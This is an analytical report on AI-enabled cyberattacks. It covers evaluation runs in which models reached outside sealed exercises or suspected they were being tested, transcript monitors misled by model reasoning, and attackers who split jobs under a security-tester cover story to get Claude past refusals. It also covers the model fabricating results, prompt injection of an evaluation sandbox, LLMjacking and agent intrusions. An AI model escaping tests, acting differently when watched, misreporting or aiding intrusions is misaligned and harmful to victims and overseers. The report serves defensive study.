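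They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer.

Anthropic's models may have improved less than it appears, because the newer ones more often suspected that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate better behaviour from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated.

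Anthropic's newer models did worse in the company's own simulation than in the other test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 did worst of Anthropic's models in both tests, but neither test gives a dependable rate for the newer models.

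### Checks before and during a run

To confirm that a test environment is sealed, a tester has to try to reach an outside address from every machine in it and with every credential the agent might find there. Opus 4.7 had direct internet access from its own machine, but Mythos 5 got access with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had their own connection. A check from the agent's machine alone would have caught only Opus 4.7's access. The full test takes little effort, and software can repeat it before each run.

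Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asks outside testers of the company's unreleased models to check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It also recommends first having the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Some tests need internet access. AISI no longer grants it by default and is building controls that allow only particular connections.

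The prompt should state what the agent may attack and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and may lead the model to treat the internet as part of the test.

A clear instruction can lose its effect within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope right before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in only 40%. Testers could repeat the limits throughout a run, but they still can't rely on the model to follow them.

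Agents also need a way to end a task they can't complete. In most of these incidents, the model went outside the exercise after its intended target had become unreachable or after it had failed for a long time to break into it. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable, which would catch a broken exercise but not a target that fails halfway through. When researchers gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of losing its target. A working command of this kind might have prevented the January intrusion, since the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to use one.

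A person or program also has to monitor the run in real time. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected connections before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. In retrospective tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents.

Whether a monitor sees the model's written reasoning affects what it flags. Another new Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the research model, because the monitor had flagged that incident only on the basis of what the model wrote about the harm it had caused. It flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone.

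A tester could run both versions and investigate whatever either one flags. In a test that should be sealed off, testers could use a simpler rule and stop the run as soon as any machine in the exercise connects to the internet, whatever the model has written about it. This rule would have worked in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

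## What model providers report about attackers who use AI

A model provider has to infer what its customers are doing from their requests, and some customers lie. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of users had been using Claude to break into companies and government agencies while telling it that they were security testers.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt, produces every answer, and knows which account sent each request and when. With a coding agent such as Claude Code, the results of the agent's commands also return to the model, so the provider may have a record of a theft before the victim notices it. The victim's logs would show the connections but not the instructions the attacker gave the agent.

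A provider can't see what an attacker does with another company's model, or with one that runs on the attacker's own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the attackers the company catches increasingly seem to use several models. An account doesn't reliably identify a person either. One attacker can open many accounts, and an attacker with a stolen API key looks like the key's owner.

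Providers often can't see the damage either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, mentions criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not confirm the claim, and the energy company is better placed to say whether it was true.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

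Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is the main account of the September case. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but named no victims. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

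The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One job might be to scan a server, and another to check whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, because security firms do the same work for their clients. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators told Claude that they worked for such firms, and it had no way to check.

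The operators kept a few decisions for themselves:

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave little guidance |
| Finding and using flaws | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to exploitation |
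| Credentials and lateral movement | Extracted credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the attack as it went along | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, and the group's own software mainly connected them to Claude. A company that could detect these tools when a person ran them could therefore also detect them when Claude did, though it had less time to react.

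Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller than it sounds, because a program can check a stolen password by trying to log in, and a person is needed only for vaguer claims, such as whether a document is valuable. According to Anthropic, other groups had automated some of this checking by 2026. One group's workflow retested whatever its agents found before adding it to a report, and a lone activist had agents vet the findings of different AI models.

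### The dispute over the evidence

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names or malware fingerprints, that other companies could search for in their own logs. Reports on espionage campaigns usually include them. Anthropic notified the affected organisations it had identified, but any victim it had missed had no indicators to check against. Outsiders also could not test the attribution to China, because Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind it.

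Nor could they check the claim that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Anthropic based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it did not define a unit of work. Two examples in Anthropic's account allow a rough check. Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, which took two to ten minutes of an operator's time. It spent two to six hours on a database theft, which took an operator five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time is

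m / (m + h)

where m is the model's time and h the operator's. Both examples give a range of about 86% to 99%, slightly above Anthropic's figure. Other units would give very different answers. Claude presumably made almost all the requests to the victims' systems, but humans made all the decisions about whom to attack, and the examples leave out the time people spent building the framework.

The speed of the campaign shows that the work was automated, but not how much of it Claude decided. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and Anthropic takes this as proof that it was working autonomously. A person can't work that fast, but an ordinary scanning program can. The transcripts could show how much Claude decided, but Anthropic has not published them.

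Anthropic has responded by sharing such details privately. It said in 2025 that it had given information to authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic continues to give technical indicators to partners in government and industry. Private sharing avoids telling attackers which of their servers investigators have found. But these attackers already knew that Anthropic had banned their accounts, so by November secrecy probably protected little.

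Guru and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, report that the attack group used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. Dozens of less dangerous attackers used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the greater danger to the way the group had Claude chain the techniques together.

Later events support the general account but not the details. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, but this is also the company's own claim. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence, because outside researchers read the transcripts of agents that had broken in without a person directing the steps. It happened ten months later and with newer models, though, so it does not prove what Claude could do in 2025. Neither account confirms the percentage, the number of victims or the attribution, and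 Anthropic now writes of a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. Claude probably did most of the hands-on work, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It could have caught the group sooner by looking at related requests together, since each one revealed so little on its own.

### Extortion with Claude Code

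Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and demand money. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports at least 17 victims in one month, including healthcare organisations, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that one person could now do what might have required a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans in that case had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out every step on a person's instructions. But Klein's description made the case sound about as autonomous as the one that Anthropic later presented as a first.

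The extortionist started from compromised VPNs, which staff use to reach an internal network from outside. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped an intruder who had only a password, however capable the AI model they used, but not one who exploited a flaw in the VPN software.

### Anthropic's 2026 reports

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a better idea of what most attackers do than individual case studies can. Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

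Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential harm. A high score means that a case looks worrying, but not necessarily that the attack succeeded. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The way they selected accounts could also have contributed, because they included only those with enough detail to analyse, and an attack on a live network probably leaves more detail than a few questions about malware.

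Anthropic's September report takes the opposite approach and describes the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

- A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild it until they no longer did. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the Drift thefts, broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
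- A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students had agents search network equipment for unknown flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14 of them.

The activist's success rate of one in three is higher than GTG-1002's, but a political party's website is probably an easier target than a government network.

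In another documented case, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's API keys for several providers. The criminal put malicious instructions into the vendor's automated evaluation sandbox (an isolated environment for testing models), which then exposed the keys. The attacker tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies within four days, but never reached the intended target, an unreleased Claude model. As with Hugging Face's dataset workers, keeping production credentials out of the sandbox would have prevented the theft.

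Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these operations. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. Autonomy lets a small group attack more organisations for the same effort but doesn't necessarily make each attack worse.

None of the break-ins involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to the models' stronger safeguards. That may be right, but attackers who evaded detection would not appear in its report.

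### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google can see more of the victims' side because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google's assessment became much more serious during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. That report covered the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic was announcing a fundamental change. By May, the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use. It drew on Mandiant's investigations as well as activity on Google's Gemini models.

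Later reports contain stronger examples. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google found attackers who took over a cloud resource with AI agents, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials, all in less than six hours. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks designed for security testing. The November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited flaws without human input, although patches for those flaws already existed.

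Microsoft (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on more than 165 trillion security signals a day. This number indicates how widely Microsoft can look, but it is not a count of attacks or of those that used AI. The company writes that AI has shortened the security cycle "from days to minutes" and that agents are beginning to automate more of an attack. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports Microsoft's warning that attackers have gained the advantage. Microsoft is more balanced in its own introduction, where it writes that AI can also help defenders work continuously and at machine speed.

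OpenAI has taken a milder view, finding in October 2025 that attackers were fitting AI into their existing work "rather than building new workflows around AI". Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, similarly describes attackers combining AI with traditional tools, but its cases are scams and influence operations. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers only influence operations, so neither 2026 report is much help in judging recent break-ins.

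| Source | What it counts or selects | How much it thinks AI adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | Mostly help with preparation, but a growing share of riskier use |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Its most notable cases | One person can do the work of a team |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Break-ins it investigated, Gemini activity and its own research | Use on an industrial scale |
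| Microsoft | Signals from its products and services | Faster attacks and faster defence |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Selected cases | More efficient versions of existing work |

Much of the disagreement arises because the providers looked at different attackers at different times. Most of the 832 accounts fit OpenAI's description fairly well, since a criminal who wants help writing malware is still doing a familiar job. Anthropic's case studies describe the most dangerous users, who it says aren't typical. Google's change of tone suggests that agent-run attacks became more common during 2026, although Google may also have become better at recognising them.

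None of these reports measures how much AI helps attackers, which would require a comparison with similar attackers who did not have it. The providers mostly offer an expert's estimate of how many people the same work would once have needed. All four companies also sell AI for defence, but Anthropic's cases are somewhat more credible than a vendor's warning about somebody else's product because they involve misuse of its own model.

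### Detection across accounts, and its cost to defenders

A provider that judges each request separately will often miss an attacker who divides the work as GTG-1002 did. It can do better by combining signs from a whole account, and from other accounts that share its payment details, internet addresses or targets. Suppose that there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest security testers, and that each sign is three times as common among attackers. If the signs are independent, the ratio of attackers to honest testers among accounts with n signs is

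3ⁿ / 10,000

With five signs, there are still about 41 honest testers for every attacker, and with eight there are about three honest testers for every two attackers. An automatic ban would hit mostly honest testers in both cases, so people need to investigate the accounts that the system flags. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

Identity checks can reduce the number of honest users whom safeguards block by mistake. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block clearly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Defenders can still use the models for riskier work that attackers also do, but they have to go through a Cyber Verification Program. This should make a cover story like GTG-1002's harder to use, because the user has to convince someone other than the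 model.

But a real security professional can also be an attacker. One of the students in the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Criminals can also fake identities, and the attacker who targeted AI companies had already automated getting through identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. A provider could instead ask for proof that the target's owner has agreed to a test, which is more relevant than the tester's identity. But this takes time and doesn't suit research on software that thousands of organisations run.

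Guru and colleagues do not count the honest users whom Anthropic's safeguards refused, so outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards strike the right balance between blocking attackers and serving honest users. Refusals hurt some users more than others. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, it had a self-hosted model it could use, but a hospital with two security staff probably would not. Defenders with confidential logs also have fewer choices than attackers, who can try another provider within minutes of being refused.

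### Indicators and patches

Providers can also help potential victims protect themselves by publishing technical indicators, such as attackers' internet addresses and domains. Anthropic did this for several cases in its September 2026 report, but had not done so for GTG-1002. Sharing indicators with other providers is also useful, because an attacker who loses one account may move to a different model.

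Indicators can expire quickly. The Russian group's agents changed its malware whenever a security product recognised it, and the group delivered the malware from disposable servers. Defenders may do better to look for behaviour that is harder to change. The group also registered its own devices in victims' systems and exported whole mailboxes, and companies can set alerts for both.

Companies also have less time to install security updates, because an update can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a company installs updates every T days, and attackers need a days after an update appears to exploit the flaw it fixes. If updates appear at random points in the cycle and a is less than T, the company is exposed for an average of

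(T − a)² / 2T

days per flaw. With monthly updates, this is 1.7 days if attackers need 20 days and 14 days if they need only one. Updating weekly would bring the second figure down to 2.6 days.

Hurried updates can cause failures, as the director of national intelligence said they had at the NSA in November. A company that can't update everything quickly should start with the systems that attackers can reach from the internet. Most of the intrusions by the criminals linked to ShinyHunters began with stolen credentials, so even perfect patching would not have stopped them.

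## What decoy systems and cloud logs show about stolen model access

A provider sees stolen access from inside its own service, but outside researchers mostly rely on honeypots, or decoy systems, and on the logs that cloud companies keep of calls to their models. Much of the published evidence on LLMjacking comes from these two sources, and a large part of it comes from one security vendor, Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks.

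### How a honeypot works

In April 2026 Sysdig was running decoy copies of Marimo, a notebook program that data scientists use to write and run Python code in a web browser. Marimo's developers had just disclosed a flaw that let strangers run commands without logging in. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) reports that the decoys held realistic but fake credentials, including cloud keys and a database password. The database was also a decoy, so when an attacker logged in to it, Sysdig knew that the attacker had found the password on the first decoy and used it.

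A decoy has no legitimate users, so nearly every visit is hostile and the operator can record all of it. But event totals can mislead, because an attacker who keeps failing can add more to them than one who succeeds at once. Clark counted 662 events in four days, and one attacker caused 195 of them (29%), partly by trying more than 15 ways to open a connection back to their own machine.

Decoys also attract a particular kind of attacker. Suppose a firm runs 50 of them at random addresses. An attacker who scans a random 10% of the internet will hit at least one with a probability of

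1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

An attacker who tries only 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion standard internet addresses has about one chance in 86,000 of reaching a decoy, even if they choose at random. A thief who finds a company's API key in a public code repository never visits a decoy, unless the key itself is bait.

Honeypots once found very few AI attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that received 8,130,731 attack attempts in about three months. The researchers identified 8 of these, about one in a million, as possibly AI-driven. They looked partly for visitors that followed planted instructions, so they could have missed agents that ignored those instructions.

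Researchers do not always disclose whether a system was a decoy, and therefore whether anyone lost data or money.

| Date | System attacked | Was it a decoy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | A web server and a cloud account | Not stated |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Model servers without passwords | Yes |
| April 2026 | Marimo notebooks | Yes |
| April 2026 | LMDeploy, a program for running models | Yes |
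| 10 May 2026 | A Marimo notebook, a cloud account and a database | Not stated |
| 29 May 2026 | A Marimo notebook and the machine it ran on | Not stated, but it contained bait |
| June 2026 | Ollama, another program for running models | Not stated |

### The first LLMjacking case

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) introduced the term in May 2024. The attackers it describes entered a web server through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They copied cloud credentials and used them to look for language models that the account could run, in this case Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud.

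The attackers' script could test credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Mistral and Google. It sent a deliberately invalid request, which cost almost nothing, and the type of error returned showed whether the account had access to the model. The attackers also checked whether the account recorded its users' prompts.

Brucato inferred that the attackers meant to sell the access, because their requests carried the name of a reverse proxy, a program that takes requests from many users and forwards them through a pool of credentials. The buyers never see the credentials, and the seller can replace a revoked one without interrupting the service.

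Installing the Laravel update would have kept these attackers out. Keeping cloud credentials off the web server would have limited what they could steal.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports more than 85,000 requests to models on Amazon's cloud, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. Sysdig tracked the attacks on a single set of credentials and could read many of the prompts, which suggests that it controlled the account. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were for role-play, mostly sexual. One prompt came from a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a diploma project about chatbots.

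People who want a chat companion or help with coursework are unlikely to have broken into a cloud account themselves, so the prompts support Brucato's inference about resale. The prompts may not be typical, though. According to its documentation, the reverse proxy will not use an Amazon key if prompt logging is on. Sysdig could therefore read only the prompts of people who had not checked for logging, and more careful criminals are probably missing from the sample.

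Other attackers had become bolder by then, enabling models the account's owner had never switched on and turning off prompt logging where they found it.

### What a stolen key costs its owner

The victim's bill depends on the price and on how fast the thief can use the model. If an account may process q million text tokens a minute in each of n cloud regions, at an average price of p dollars per million, the largest possible bill for a day is

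q × p × 1,440 × n

Brucato assumed a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions and Claude 2's average price of $16 per million tokens, which gives $46,080 a day. Four months later, Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 because Claude 3 Opus was more expensive. Sysdig did not publish its calculation, but the model's launch prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens give a similar result. The table uses Brucato's limit and changes only the price.

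| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | One region, one day | Four regions, one day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | $8 / $24 | $11,520 | $46,080 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $15 / $75 | $32,400 | $129,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $17,280 | $69,120 |

At current prices, the worst day's cost therefore falls between Sysdig's two estimates. Actual limits vary by account, and a large company's may be much higher.

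The calculation also assumes that half of the text tokens are output, which is too many for a chat. A chat program resends the whole conversation at every turn, so most of the text is input. If output makes up only 10%, the last figure in the table falls to about $32,000.

Sysdig observed use well below the maximum. If each of the 61,000 requests on 11 July had used 4,000 input and 300 output tokens, they would have cost about $5,000 in total at Claude 3 Opus prices. On most other days Sysdig saw only hundreds of requests.

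Sysdig calculated both of its estimates rather than taking them from actual bills. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) provided better evidence in November 2026, when Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) puts the worst cases at more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. Sysdig's worst case has therefore now happened, though these figures don't show what a typical victim loses.

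TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* mentions $100,000 bills "in minutes" in its subheading. At Fable 5.2's average price, spending that much in ten minutes would take more than 400 million text tokens a minute, over 800 times Brucato's limit. Spending it in a day would take about 2.9 million a minute, which is much more plausible.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court over the resale of model access through keys that belonged to real customers. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, Microsoft named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the group Storm-2139.

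Microsoft alleges that the group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with access to AI services. Some members built tools that bypassed the services' safety limits, and others adapted and sold them. The buyers used the tools to make harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. According to Microsoft, some suspected members then wrote to its lawyers and blamed one another. This lends some support to Microsoft's account, although allegations in a lawsuit are not proof.

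The case counts as documented because Microsoft runs the service and could see its customers' keys being misused. A honeypot would probably have missed it, since the group didn't need to scan the internet for badly protected servers. Secret scanning, which searches code and public pages for exposed keys, would have been the most direct defence, as long as somebody revoked each key promptly.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

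Thieves can use a company's model server without a key if the company leaves it open. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes decoys that the security vendor Pillar set up to look like such servers. Bots scanned the internet for model servers without a password. Within two to eight hours on average, somebody tested which models the servers offered and how good the answers were. Cohen and Fogel link these tests to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price.

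Cohen and Fogel recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, but these came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel do not say how many sessions belonged to silver.inc, so the total is better read as a measure of general interest in exposed AI servers.

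The timing is weak evidence for the link to silver.inc, because anyone can read the scan results that seem to have guided the tests. Pillar could test the link by buying access from the marketplace and checking whether its own requests arrived at a decoy. Cohen and Fogel also name an operator, "Hecker", from a greeting on the marketplace's administration page, but this is an alias and doesn't identify a person.

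Because of the discounts, a seller receives $40 to $60 when a buyer uses $100 worth of a stolen service, so the victim loses roughly twice what the thief earns. The gap can be far larger with a flat rate. David mentions Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. At Fable 5.2's average price, $60 pays for 2.5 million text tokens, which a thief working at Brucato's limit would use in five minutes. A reseller who paid for the access could not offer heavy users such a plan.

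Buyers take a risk too. In August 2026, SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Coding-Agent Trap* described a decoy model server that somebody had found and offered to others as a "free" service. A real user connected a coding agent, which sent the decoy the session's history, the contents of the user's folders and a list of the agent's tools. A criminal running the server could have read all this and sent back harmful instructions.

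The attackers Pillar observed were looking for model servers that required no password or key, so requiring one on every server would have stopped them.

### LMDeploy

LMDeploy is a less popular program for running models, developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory. In April 2026 its developers disclosed a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server fetch an address the outsider chooses. Users of a model that reads images can send it a link to a picture, and LMDeploy followed any such link without checking whether it led into the internal network of the company running the server.

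According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack reached the company's decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the flaw on its main advisory page. Over eight minutes, the attacker tried to get the machine's cloud credentials, looked for databases behind it and probed a function that can disconnect the servers in a cluster from one another. Nobody had published working attack code, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory.

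The time to the first recorded attack rises to about 84 hours if it is counted from 18 April, when LMDeploy's own code repository posted a notice about the flaw, three days before the main listing. Sysdig excludes this notice because such notices are hard to search for. It also set up the decoy only after the main listing, so the decoy could not have recorded an earlier attack. Sysdig suggests that language models help attackers turn advisories into working attacks, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence that this attacker used one.

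One attacker on one decoy is weak evidence of how quickly attackers generally act. But Sysdig's Marimo decoys had been attacked even sooner, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory for the Marimo flaw.

Companies that cannot install updates within hours can limit a model server's connections to the storage that holds its models and the system that collects its logs, which are normally all it needs to reach. Amazon also offers a stricter version of the service that gives machines their cloud credentials. This version first requires a kind of request that attackers could not send through this flaw.

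### An agent inside the network

On 10 May 2026 an attacker used the same Marimo flaw to enter a notebook and reached an internal database 69 minutes later. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) concludes that a language model agent ran the steps after entry. Sysdig is the only source for the intrusion.

| Time (UTC) | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 18:23:44 | The attacker connects to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | The attacker starts searching it for credentials |
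| 19:26:31 | A stolen cloud key comes into use for the first time |
| 19:26:52 | The attacker requests a login key from the cloud account's store of secrets |
| 19:30:30 | The attacker uses the login key to enter an internal server |
| 19:32:23 | The last command copies the contents of several database tables |

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times he reports support the figure in The Hacker News, "a little over an hour". The attacker did nothing visible for most of this time. About 62 minutes passed between the start of the search for credentials and the first use of the cloud key. Morin (2026), writing for Sysdig in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, says there was "no hesitation between steps", which fits the final two minutes on the internal server but not the whole attack.

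Clark gives four reasons for thinking that an agent was at work:

- The attacker copied tables from a database that nothing on the server had identified. Eight seconds earlier, however, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables. If that request worked, even a simple script could have picked out the promising names.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands. A prepared script would have no reason to contain it, though a person might type it.
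- The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that help a program read it. This suggests automation, but a careful programmer might do the same.
- The attacker took a password from one command's output and used it in the next. A script can do this too if its author expected to find the password there.

Clark argues that the combination rules out both a script and a person. He also points to the six internet addresses behind the final commands, but these are weaker evidence because the attacker used a Cloudflare service that automatically spreads requests over many addresses. An agent is still the most likely explanation, although a person who pasted in commands written by a language model would leave many of the same traces.

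Sysdig had better evidence in a second case, on 29 May. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker whose software followed an instruction that the defender had hidden in an error message, a use of indirect prompt injection. A person would probably have overlooked the message, and an ordinary script would have had no reason to obey it. The planted instruction also suggests that the system was a decoy.

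The second agent got further into the infrastructure. The notebook ran in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but this container had access to the controls for creating others. The agent created one with full access to the machine and read the machine's password file and login keys. It then used the notebook's token to read all the secrets in the notebook's part of the cluster, including an OpenAI API key. An application container should never have access to those controls, and a notebook's token should not be able to read other programs' secrets.

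Attackers now routinely search for model keys. Some visitors to Sysdig's April decoys looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys by name. Morin describes JADEPUFFER, Sysdig's name for an extortion attack in which an agent collected keys for language models and cloud services, then encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries and left a ransom demand.

### Stolen capacity as the engine of an attack tool

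On 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server that had no password. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the tool used the server's models to identify software on a target, match it to known flaws, write attack code and look for credentials in stolen files. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours that day and returned for six and a half hours on 14 June.

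The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read how each stage worked. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and a conventional program then checked whether the attack had worked. This check addresses the false reports of success that held back the group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case.

Every target was on a private practice network. The instructions described the work as an authorised test. Many attackers claim this, but the developer could have had permission to test these targets. Clark accepts that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, but the developer had no right to use somebody else's server to build it. The developer kept adding stages and rewriting old ones, so the models' answers must have been of some use.

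Morin later called the server "a victim's" and wrote that the attacker had used a model with its safeguards removed. Clark was more cautious on both points in his original account. He wrote that Sysdig had "visibility" into the server, which could also describe a decoy. The tool requested at least seven models by name, and the one without safeguards appeared only in its first requests. Three of the others were commercial models that Ollama does not offer, so a request for a model does not show that the server ran it.

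Zenity Labs, part of another security vendor, has seen exposed Ollama servers used against a real target. An operator told an attack agent to target an established French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before it was complete, so nobody knows whether the agent would have got in.

Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. This shows how much capacity is available to thieves, but not how much they use. Ollama does not require a password by default, so the owner has to put a program that does in front of it, or make the server reachable only from the internal network. A spending cap doesn't help, because the owner doesn't pay per token. The owner would notice only a busy machine, and could limit each user's requests.

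### Caps, logs and quick revocation

For paid services, a daily cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. If a thief spends r dollars an hour, the cap is C dollars a day and the service takes h hours to enforce it, the loss over d days is at most

d × (C + r × h)

Brucato's limit in one region and Fable 5.2's average price give an r of $720. The table assumes a $300 cap and a thief who starts at the beginning of the day.

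| Time until revocation | No cap | Cap enforced at once | Cap enforced an hour late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| 1 day | $17,280 | $300 | $1,020 |
| 12 days | $207,360 | $3,600 | $12,240 |

A cap based on billing data that arrives eight hours late would allow a loss of about $6,000 a day, or 20 times its stated limit. An alert based on the same data would be just as late, and somebody would also have to read it. A company should therefore check whether its provider's "budget" actually stops requests or only sends an email.

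A daily cap, like a monthly one, locks the owner out once a thief reaches it, in this case after 25 minutes, so each key needs its own cap. Such caps also limit the damage from costly requests to a public chatbot, which an attacker can send without a stolen key.

Blocking unused regions is even simpler. A company that runs its models in one region and blocks the other three cuts Brucato's worst case by three quarters without affecting its normal work. It can also block models it doesn't use, since attackers have enabled such models themselves.

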